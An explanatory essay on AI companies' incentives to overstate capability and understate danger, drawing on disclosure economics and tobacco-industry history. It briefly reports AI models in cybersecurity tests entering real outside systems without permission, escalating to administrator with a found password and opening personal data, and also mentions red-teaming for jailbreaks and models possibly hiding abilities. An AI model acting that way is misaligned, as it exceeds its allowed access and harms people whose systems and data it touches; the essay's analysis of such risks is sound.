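# Why AI companies overstate capability and understate danger, and how to correct for it

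## What do AI companies say about capability and danger, and to whom?

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks for people. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. These companies know more about their models than anyone outside does, because they run most of the tests, their staff work with new models before customers can, and some models never go on sale. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic was assessing the risks of one model in August 2026 that it meant to keep for its own employees. That model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

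Outsiders' beliefs about AI depend heavily on what AI companies tell them, and the companies make or lose money depending on those beliefs. Critics charge that companies therefore overstate what their models can do and understate the harm. This charge is hard to judge as a whole because the companies make very different kinds of statements to very different audiences. A capability claim is about what a model can do now or will be able to do. A danger claim is about harm that a model does or could do, or about how well safeguards prevent it.

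### Claims about capability

The most exact capability claims are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to score and compare models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability". Outsiders can in principle check such a claim by running the same tasks, but this was difficult with Fable 5. The model sits behind classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request and divert risky ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests Fable 5 refused some questions and Opus 4.8 answered others in its place, so an outside score for Fable 5 could partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic had started to keep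 every prompt for 30 days.

Buyers care more about whether a product helps with real work, and companies' claims about that are looser. Anthropic's launch post cites a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 took one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. The one-day figure was measured, but the two months is an estimate, since presumably nobody had a team do the job by hand for comparison. Anthropic also chose which customers to quote, and acknowledged this by introducing the comments as "a selection". In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI similarly pitched its November models as "a new standard for professional work".

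AI companies also make forecasts about models that do not exist yet. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own) that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Associated Press). Nobody can check such a forecast until the date arrives, and even then the word "could" leaves room for argument. Forecasts still matter a good deal, most of all to investors, because a share price depends on expected future earnings.

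### Claims about danger

Some danger claims concern harm that is happening now. In the system card for Fable 5, the document published with the model to report its tests and safeguards, Anthropic admitted to "some regressions" in how the model responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It also saw room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic said it had largely dealt with these issues by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own chat service. This reassurance is limited because other businesses that build products on the model write their own instructions.

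Companies also make claims about whether their safeguards are adequate. In June Anthropic judged Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It had paid outsiders to attack them, and in more than 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a model for almost any forbidden request. In the same passage it disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief first session. This evidence is fairly specific, but whether the safeguards are robust "enough" also depends on how much risk is acceptable, and Anthropic set that level for itself.

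The remaining danger claims are about catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic is much less worried about its existing models, but in September it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. There is no series of past cases to check such estimates against, so readers can only examine the reasoning behind them.

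### Where each claim appears

Launch posts are advertising, and they contain most of the benchmark scores and nearly all the customer stories. System cards have a narrower readership of researchers, officials and journalists, and they cover both capability and danger. In the abstract of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced "a striking leap in scores" and then turned to safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics from health answers and made-up facts to deception of users and whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it makes its case for safety claim by claim. One heading in its *Risk Report* (2026) is "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", and in a later section on limitations the company concedes that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

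Most of the results in these documents come from first-party evaluations, which the model's developer runs itself. The GPT-6 Astra card also includes third-party evaluations, which somebody else runs, by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outside testing can add. It describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's next flagship after getting access on October 26, 22 days before release. SecureBio switched between versions with different layers of protection and found that, with the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. It told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every one. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed, but an outsider had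 found and reported a weak inner layer of defence. Still, OpenAI decided which versions SecureBio saw and when. Outsiders also seldom learn how a company chooses which results to publish, a question that *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) includes in its interview guide for people who run such tests.

Company leaders talk most freely about the future in interviews and testimony, which reach the public and legislators. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and proposed that the government license the most capable models. Nobody holds interviewees to account for bad forecasts. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but an opinion about the future can rarely be proved to be a lie.

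Share-sale filings work under stricter rules. US law requires a company that offers shares to the public to list risk factors, meaning what could harm the investment, and buyers can sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26. The risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX, by Ortutay's count. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Facebook's parent Meta.

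Anthropic disclosed to investors in October that four of its models had got into real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, but warned that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Customers had read in June that the safeguards for one product were robust enough. The two statements do not contradict each other, because the October warning was about the years ahead, but someone who read only the June statement would get a different picture of the company from someone who read only the October one.

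A long list of risks is not strong evidence of candour. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share sales, pointed out that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The threat of lawsuits gives them reason to list everything they can think of. The list is also written for investors. For example, Anthropic described a possible safety incident at any AI company chiefly as something that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little on the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

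### One ability, two readers

The same ability can make a model both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a firm repair its own code or help a criminal break into somebody else's. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level on its own scale of dangerous abilities that none of its models had reached before. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The rating is a warning, but it also advertises Astra to security customers. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, conveyed both the skill and the danger, and added that OpenAI was releasing the model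 anyway. By November OpenAI had also given the Critical rating to a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in that model's system card, while selling it as a "go-to model for everyday work", as noted in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

In biology, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing gene therapies, predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The model beat specialised software, and Anthropic said the same skill could help malicious users design dangerous viruses.

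So a company does best if readers believe both that the ability is real and that the danger is under control. Anthropic has built this into what it sells. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while only approved organisations get Mythos, which has fewer. The arrangement may well be sensible, but it also means that Fable customers learn how powerful their own model is from every statement about how dangerous Mythos would be without safeguards.

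Customers and regulators read claims about safeguards differently. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that in early September OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might block legitimate work, while Anthropic promised that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often. To a customer, fewer interruptions mean a better product, but a regulator has to ask whether the filter has become more accurate or only looser, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

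### The charge and its two rivals

The charge is that AI companies, on average, overstate capability and understate danger. The reasons one company might do both are economic. One rival view is that companies exaggerate danger too, because a frightening product sounds powerful. Another is that people at these companies mostly say what they believe.

Careful readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagreed about whether it played down danger, used danger as a selling point, or described it candidly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" because it mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and otherwise tried to sound like a normal business. Ortutay observed that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main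 selling point. Mills called the risk factors "unusually candid". They disagree partly because they have different beliefs about the actual danger. Mowshowitz thinks it is very great, so a filing that would alarm most people seems tame to him. Judging whether a company overstates or understates a risk requires an independent estimate of that risk, and there is no agreed estimate for extinction.

Some evidence suggests that staff at AI companies are sincere when they warn of danger. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, though he considered the risk from current models low. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, named commercial pressure as one reason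 the companies pressed on regardless. Such statements are easier to believe because they are awkward for an employer about to sell shares. But companies with sincere staff can still overstate capability and understate danger, because the staff can be wrong and the marketing department can choose what to publish.

### Lying, selection and sincere optimism

A misleading statement can come about in quite different ways, and what cures one does nothing for another.

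A company lies when it says something it believes to be false, such as reporting a score of 90% when it knows the model got 70%. The remedy is to repeat the test, demand the records, and punish the liar. Lying about benchmark scores is risky because rivals and customers can run many of the same tests within days.

Selective reporting means publishing true results and leaving out the unfavourable ones. Suppose two models are equally good, so that each benchmark is a coin toss between them, and one company runs ten. It will win at least three about 95 times in 100. It can then publish three real wins, and repeating those three tests will probably confirm them. Because checking the published results won't reveal the missing ones, the remedy is to find out what else the company ran, or to have somebody else choose the tests before anyone knows the scores.

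Sincere optimism is harder to deal with. The speaker has seen all the evidence, hides none of it, and still reads it too favourably, perhaps because years of work and a lot of money depend on the answer. Fines do not help because the speaker has not lied, and full publication helps only if someone without a stake then reviews the evidence. A record of past forecasts also helps, because it shows how overconfident the speaker usually is. Sincere alarm needs the same checks. People who fear that AI could end humanity have a strong reason to join a company that claims to take the danger seriously, so the opinions inside such a company are not a fair sample of informed opinion.

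Outsiders can sometimes tell these apart. If nobody else can reproduce a published score under the same conditions, that suggests a lie or a mistake. If the scores reproduce but the unpublished results are worse than the published ones, the company has been selecting what to publish. And if neutral experts review all the evidence and are more pessimistic than the company, the most likely explanation is that the company is optimistic without realizing it.

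## Why would one company lean both ways at once?

An AI company usually does best when people think its models are very capable and not very dangerous. But its success depends on several groups, and each rewards something a little different.

### What each audience rewards

Shares in an AI company are worth more if investors expect fast progress, because much of the profit they are paying for would come from models that nobody has built yet. Danger matters to investors insofar as it could cost the company money, through lawsuits, bans or lost customers. Shareholders lose nothing if a model harms strangers and nobody traces the harm to the company. Investors also have trouble checking what companies tell them. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, a 2025 commentary in Tech Policy Press, complained that listed companies disclosed "only platitudes", which left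 room for "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating a product's AI to attract money.

Good researchers can choose their employer, and many prefer to work on the strongest models, so a company gains if they think it is ahead. Many also worry about AI and want an employer that takes the danger seriously. A company can appeal to them by saying that the technology is dangerous and that the company is more careful than its competitors. Alarm about AI in general helps the company recruit them, but alarm about its own safeguards probably doesn't.

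Customers will pay for usefulness and for safety that they notice themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives usefulness as one reason for companies to work on honesty in models, because a model that makes up fewer facts could sell in new markets. Customers have much less reason to pay to protect other people, and they know little about expected harm. As *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out, this makes it hard for them to put pressure on companies that spend too little on safety. They could wait to see which products fail, but people would get hurt in the meantime.

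Regulators can delay or forbid a release, so a company wants them to believe that its safeguards work. If the rules get stricter as models become more capable, the company also has a reason to play down what its models can do, which it never has with investors. Regulators mostly cannot check a company's claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a system in which the companies themselves, or evaluators they hire, do most of the verifying, while competition rewards speed over thorough safety work.

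Courts act after harm has occurred, and they work from documents. A company is in trouble if it knew about a danger and kept quiet. A broad warning that a model may cause harm is therefore an easy way for a company to protect itself, while an internal memo about a specific fault can be used against it. This helps explain why share prospectuses list so many risks, and it also gives lawyers a reason to want few written records of actual faults.

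A company that tries to please all of these groups will seem to exaggerate in one document and reassure in the next.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Companies with a motive to mislead may not mislead anyone, because buyers know that sellers want to look good. Under some conditions, this knowledge is enough to make sellers reveal the truth.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in the box and isn't allowed to lie, but can stay silent. A sensible buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".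 The seller can't gain by being vague and might as well give the true number.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, uses the example of students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 show their grades. The students who stay silent then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing theirs. Once they do, the average of those still silent drops to 2.45, and the students between 2.45 and 2.9 gain from showing theirs too. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

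Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman or regulated firm that has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer or regulator can tell that a piece is missing, their best policy is to assume it is very bad, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism." The firm then does best to reveal everything. If a system card left out a test of whether the model helps with bioweapons, a reader following this policy would assume the result was very bad.

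Hardly anyone reads system cards like that, and the theory explains why. It applies only to statements that outsiders can check. Grossman contrasted the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A benchmark score is more like the number of oranges, while Anthropic's judgement that Fable 5's safeguards were "robust enough" is more like the doctor's claim. The theory also assumes buyers are sure that the seller knows the answer, but they often aren't sure of this for danger tests.

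### When nobody knows whether the company ran the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping competitors. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

AI companies plainly test their models, but outsiders can't always tell which tests they have run. Outsiders can be sure that a company has tested its model on coding, yet have no idea whether it has measured how the model treats a lonely user over six months. Smith doubts that a firm could know nothing about its own earnings, and the same doubt applies to AI companies for some tests but not others.

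Suppose that the danger of a model is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that the company has tested for it with probability q. If it has tested, it knows the number and must either publish it truthfully or keep quiet. If it has not tested, it has nothing to publish and cannot prove that. Either way, the company wants outsiders to think the danger is as low as possible.

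When a company publishes no test results, outsiders have to estimate how dangerous its AI is. Call their estimate T. A company that has tested its AI will publish any result below T, because that looks better than silence, and hide any result above T. T also has to equal the real average danger among silent companies, or outsiders would learn to correct it.

It is easier to work with t = T/100. Silent companies are of two types. Those that never tested make up 1 − q of all companies, and their average danger is 1/2. Those that tested and hid the result make up q(1 − t), and their average danger is halfway between t and 1, which is (1 + t)/2. The average over everyone who is silent must be t:

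(1 − q) × 1/2 + q(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2 = t × [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)]

The left side simplifies to (1 − qt²)/2 and the right side to t − qt². Doubling both and collecting terms gives

qt² − 2t + 1 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is t = (1 − √(1 − q))/q, so T = 100(1 − √(1 − q))/q.

| Chance that the company tested (q) | It hides results above | Share of tested companies that hide | Average of published results |
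|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 49% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 41% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 24% | 38 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 9% | 45 |

To check the row for q = 0.5, take 1,000 companies. The 500 that never tested average 50. Of the other 500, 207 hide results that average about 79. Together, these 707 silent companies average 58.6, which is the cut-off.

A careful reader here estimates 59 for each silent company, which is right on average. But this reader cannot tell a company at 95 from one at 60, and will think somewhat too badly of companies that haven't tested. A careless reader who averages the published results does much worse, getting 29 when the true average is 50.

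The same arithmetic applies to capability, in the opposite direction. If q is 0.5, companies hide capability scores below 41 and publish the rest, which average 71. So a company could publish only true results on both capability and danger, and a careless reader would still put its capability at 71 and its danger at 29 when both average 50.

### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified. "The risk is low" is close to cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such talk can still carry some information. In its model, a better-informed speaker whose interests differ slightly from the listener's reveals only which range the truth lies in.

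Suppose again that danger runs from 0 to 100, and that the company wants outsiders to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. It still wants them to take some precautions, because an accident could ruin the company too. Exact figures are then useless. A company at 60 would say 50, outsiders would add 10 to correct for this, and the company would lower its figure further. But two vague words can work, with "low" meaning below 70 and "high" meaning above it. Outsiders who hear "low" assume 35, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" assume 85. A company at exactly 70 wants them to believe 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it has no preference between the words. Companies below 70 prefer "low" and companies above it prefer "high", so all of them use the words honestly.

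So "low" covers 70% of the scale. The reassuring word covers more of the scale as the conflict of interest grows, and if the company wanted belief to fall 25 points short of the truth, it would say "low" every time. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the lecturer contrasts it with the case of a job applicant who tells an employer that he is good. He would say so whatever the truth, so the employer learns nothing. Readers did learn that something had changed when Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" risk, but they should expect each of the company's reassuring words to cover a wide range of risk levels.

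### One statement, two audiences

A company that wants different things from different listeners may be more honest when they all hear the same statement. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a firm that wants a high credit rating and low wage demands. In private, it would tell the rating agency that profits are excellent and the union that they are poor, whatever the truth, so neither would believe it. If it has to make one public statement to both, its incentives to overstate and understate profits can cancel out.

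Suppose a company's AI model is either powerful or weak, and consider some invented numbers. If the model is powerful, being thought powerful brings in 5 units from investors and costs 3 in regulation. If it is weak, being thought powerful brings in only 3, because investors soon find out, and costs 5, because restrictions hurt a struggling company more. A company that can make only one public statement gains 2 by calling a powerful model powerful and loses 2 by calling a weak one powerful, so it tells the truth. If it can speak to each audience separately, it has no reason to tell the truth, because it wants investors to think the model is powerful and regulators to think it is weak, whichever is true.

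The second audience can also ruin communication with the first. In another of their examples, a firm could talk credibly to investors in private, but in public it worries that good news will attract a competitor. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a firm whose financing deal is visible to both investors and a competitor. In the outcomes they consider reasonable, the firm's average profit across good and bad news is as high as possible given how the competitor reacts. So a firm may hide news its investors want if revealing it would help the competitor too much.

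AI companies seem to face fairly weak pressure against overstating capability and understating danger at once, mainly because "very able" and "well guarded" do not contradict each other. Investors like hearing both, and regulators like hearing the second. The pressure is weaker still when companies can address each audience separately. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that tracks what AI developers publish, warned in 2026 that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. This may help a regulator who can check the documents, but it also lets a company tell officials one thing and the public another.

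Competitors also see warnings about danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that has found proof of a dangerous ability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders patch their software. But advanced projects find dangerous abilities more often, so publishing also signals to a rival that the company is ahead, and the rival may speed up in response. That response hurts advanced companies more than others, so in the model they warn less.

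Made-up numbers in Ding's formulas illustrate the effect. In this example, 60% of companies with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the warner is at least 40% likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced company loses 3 units and any other company loses 1. A company gains 2.3 units from giving a warning and loses anywhere from 0 to 10 preparing it. The rival then speeds up after half of all warnings, and advanced companies warn 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the others.

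The evidence for this is thin so far. Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release plans. But OpenAI says it launched a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### The incentive not to test

A law that makes companies publish what they know, so that they can't hide bad results, can backfire by discouraging them from testing. In the worked example with q = 0.5, a silent company looks 58.6 dangerous. A company that tests, publishes good results and hides bad ones looks 41.4 dangerous on average, so testing improves its image by 17.2 points. If the law requires companies to publish every result, silence means only that a company hasn't tested, so a silent company looks 50 dangerous. A company that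 tests also looks 50 on average, so testing no longer helps its image but still costs money.

Economists have studied the link between testing and disclosure since at least Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984). Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analysed it for product risks, where both disclosure rules and liability for keeping quiet reduce a firm's incentive to learn about the risks. Ignorance of the risks can be a defence in court, so the firm may prefer not to test for them.

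Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may keep quiet spend more on gathering information than is good for society, and concluded that they should have to disclose it. He distinguished information that can raise the value of the thing sold from mere foreknowledge. Danger tests on AI models often produce information that can raise a model's value, because staff can fix the problems they find, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's tests. A rule that discouraged such tests would do real damage, which is an argument for requiring the tests themselves.

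Herresthal, of the University of Bonn, compared hidden with observable testing when the decision maker has a stricter safety standard than the tester. When hidden testing benefits the tester, it also benefits the decision maker if the two disagree strongly enough, but harms the decision maker if they disagree only a little. So a regulator may not always be better off seeing every test as it happens.

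### Leaning without deceit

The explanations so far assume that the company knows the truth and chooses what to say, but the same lean can arise among people who are entirely sincere.

Milgrom showed that the winner of a sealed-bid auction tends to overestimate the prize, because the person who overestimates most bids most. Founding an AI company is a little like winning such an auction. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and five people make independent estimates that could fall anywhere from 50 to 150. Each person is right on average, but the highest of the five estimates averages about 133, and the person who made it is the most likely to raise the money and start. If the same five people estimate a danger that is really 100, the lowest estimate averages about 67, and the person who made it is the least likely to hold back.

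This argument is weaker for danger, because some founders, Amodei among them, are very worried about AI. A worried founder may still start an AI company if he believes the world is safer with his company building the technology. So founders are likely to be unusually confident in their own safeguards, even if they are not unusually relaxed about AI.

A company also attracts people who share its outlook, and people who stop believing in its plans leave. Average opinion inside can therefore drift further from opinion outside even if no one who stays changes their mind.

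Some people change their minds, usually in the direction that benefits them financially. Staff who own shares would like good results to be true, and this can affect ordinary decisions such as which results to double-check. Suppose a noisy danger test is equally likely to give any score from 0 to 100. Staff accept a score under 50, but a higher one looks like a bug, so they run the test again and keep the second score. The average score falls from 50 to 37.5. If they do the same with low scores on a capability test, that average rises to 62.5. Each rerun is defensible because surprising scores often come from bugs, but the averages shift because nobody checks the welcome scores for bugs too.

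### Four ways to manage information

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, groups the ways firms can obscure risk into four practices, drawing on the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies. Firms can engage in some of these practices without bad intent.

Information generation means influencing what research happens and how. OpenAI did this by controlling SecureBio's access to GPT-6.2 Astra. The company may have had good reasons, but its choices limited what the testers could find.

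Information visibility means controlling who sees the results, both inside and outside the firm. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, gave xAI and Midjourney 14 out of 100. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, neither company shared any information about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them.

Companies can shape how far people trust evidence of risk, a practice Ezell and Bucknall call perceived information credibility. After Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview in April, Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". He may have been partly right, but the remark gave listeners a reason to discount evidence about an ability that OpenAI's models were also acquiring.

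Information acknowledgment means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. The brief mention of human extinction in Anthropic's prospectus could be an example, but this is debatable, because a company that hid the risk completely would have left it out.

### What pushes towards candour

Incentives like the ones above cannot be the whole explanation. Smith notes that managers in ordinary firms often publish bad news about their companies, and cites a 2020 study which found that disclosure models of this kind cannot explain how often they do it. AI companies also differ a great deal from one another, and Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

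Reputation is one reason for candour. A company that admits its faults is easier to believe later, which matters most when it deals with the same customers and officials repeatedly. Anthropic may have gained some trust by admitting the regressions in Fable 5. But this incentive depends on people later finding out who was right, so it is strong for benchmark scores and weak for forecasts of catastrophe.

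Liability works better than reputation when the harm is easy to prove. In the worked example with q = 0.5, if a company expects hiding a result to bring a penalty worth 10 points of perceived danger, it hides results above 68 instead of 59. To stop all hiding, the expected penalty would have to be worth 50 points, because the most dangerous company gains that much by looking average. If courts catch only one hider in five, the actual penalty must be worth 250 points. Real penalties are probably much smaller. Dye observed in a later paper on required disclosure that firms still choose whether to obey, because monitoring is imperfect and penalties are limited and uncertain.

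Rivals can catch inflated benchmark scores, and a company with better safeguards has a reason to point out a competitor's weak ones. Rivals are a much less useful check when a claim flatters the whole industry. If every AI company gains from the belief that AI will soon transform the economy, none has much reason to dispute it, and none wants customers to think that safeguards are generally poor.

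Former employees can say what the company would rather not, though confidentiality agreements may bind them and some still own shares. Those who speak out often left unhappy, so their accounts probably lean somewhat towards alarm. But they can say which tests the company ran, even without giving the results, and the company can then no longer hide a result by pretending the test never happened.

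## What did tobacco and oil companies know, and what did they say?

Outsiders can seldom compare what a company told the public with what its own staff believed. Cigarette companies are an exception, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of internal documents. The same comparison is possible on a smaller scale for the oil company Exxon, because in 2015 journalists uncovered its old memos about climate change.

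### Selling doubt

By 1953 several research teams had linked smoking to lung cancer, and smokers were starting to worry. That December the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to December 14, while PBS's *A Council of War* dates it to December 15. The executives brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which described "a serious problem of public relations" in a December 24 memo. Together they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which sounded like a scientific body but was run by Hill & Knowlton from one floor below the firm's own offices in the Empire State Building.

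On January 4, 1954, the committee published a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million Americans. Fourteen companies and trade associations sponsored it, according to *TIRC Announced*, a note in an archive of industry documents. In it, they questioned the evidence that smoking causes cancer, assured smokers that cigarettes were safe, and promised to pay for impartial research.

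In January 1954 some of this was at least arguable because the evidence was only a few years old, but it soon became much harder to defend. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, recounts that the American Cancer Society reported in 1954 that smokers had a 52% higher death rate, and that the US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer ten years later. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they kept telling the public that the question was open.

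In a 1969 memo, an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* explains that policymakers act more easily when experts agree, but research always leaves some uncertainty. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore gains if ordinary uncertainty looks like a controversy, even if the company doesn't win the scientific argument.

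The delay helped the companies even after the government acted. The first US rule, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry one line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a proposal in South Dakota to put a skull and crossbones on every pack.

### Paying for research

In the 1970s scientists began to publish evidence that tobacco smoke also harms people who breathe it second-hand, and the companies responded with the same methods. In 1978 the Roper Organization advised the industry's trade association that the long-run "antidote" was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Ten years later, at a meeting in London, Philip Morris proposed setting up teams of scientists around the world to review the literature or do new work "to keep the controversy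 alive". American lawyers would help organise the teams.

Lawyers had a large part in the research itself. Bero describes law firms that chose and funded projects on how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health, which drew attention away from tobacco. At Brown & Williamson, the legal department controlled who saw internal scientific reports. In 1986 the company's lawyer, J. K. Wells, wrote that its affiliate British American Tobacco should, in several countries, "cease producing information" that could help people suing the companies. His advice is consistent with economic models in which liability for what a company knows can discourage it from finding out.

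Tobacco companies sometimes hid their involvement in research. According to UCSF's *Tobacco industry cover-up of 1981 passive smoke study revealed*, the industry was secretly behind a study meant to refute influential Japanese findings on passive smoking. Companies could also influence articles before publication. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of an industry-funded article on infant deaths with the published version. The conclusions about second-hand smoke changed after Philip Morris executives commented on the first draft.

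Bero found no consistent link between industry funding and the quality of a study's design, so even a careful reader could not reliably spot such work by its poor methods. The bias could come from the choice of question, how researchers carried out the study, or the decision whether to publish it.

*Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 English-language reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors with no declared conflicts of interest rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were trying to show. The assessors and one of the study's authors also classified each review's conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted a review's author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew the author had received money from it or taken part in activities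 it sponsored.

Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review status, only affiliation predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose one in eight unaffiliated reviewers finds no harm, which is odds of 1 to 7. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 88.4 gives nearly 13 to 1, so an affiliated reviewer would find no harm about 93% of the time. The interval is wide because the sample was small, but even its lower end would give 70%.

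This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Reviewers could also disagree honestly. A large European study published in 1998 found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, and an effect of that size is hard to separate from chance and other causes. Ten reviews without known industry ties also found no harm. But affiliated and unaffiliated reviewers had the same literature, so the difficulty of interpreting it cannot explain why their conclusions differed so much. Whether the industry changed reviewers' opinions or only chose reviewers who already held them, an affiliated reviewer's reassurance was very weak evidence that smoke was safe.

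### The safer cigarette

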